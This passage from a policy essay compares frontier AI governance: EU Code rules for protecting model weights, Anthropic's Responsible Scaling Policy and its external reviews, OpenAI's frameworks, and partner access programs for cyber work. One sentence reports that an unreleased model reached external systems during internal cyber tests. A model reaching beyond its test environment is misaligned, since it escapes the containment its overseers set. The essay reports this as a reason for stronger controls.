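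The Code's security rules favour hosted access for everyone else. Developers should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, restrict copying, and use confidential computing where appropriate. The register would be unreliable if a partner could copy the weights freely. The security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, an exemption that resembles the marginal approach to risk.

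Leading laboratories have recently paid more attention to outsiders in their own frameworks. Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in February, Anthropic (2026) publishes Risk Reports on its models and in some circumstances has outside experts review them with few or no redactions. Since April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, also has rules on when reviews take place and what access reviewers get. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the greater transparency but found that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Reviewers can check a report's reasoning by reading it,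 but they need access to the model to check its measurements.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law. It is still based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which forbids deploying a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version in August, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

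Partners' own tests can go wrong in similar ways. After incidents in outside partners' cyber evaluations, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or lowers safeguards, and how partners handle credentials. It also planned to set clearer expectations for monitoring and for when a test must stop. A Responsible Access Policy would have settled these questions before the tests began.

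Kembery and Reed criticised OpenAI's original framework for reserving dangerous models for trusted parties without saying who counted as trusted. The entry requirements of OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now largely define this for cyber work, but they specify much less about when a partner can count on keeping its access. OpenAI can suspend a security firm in Daybreak at its sole discretion, whereas an evaluator covered by the EU Code can publish an unwelcome finding without fear of retaliation.
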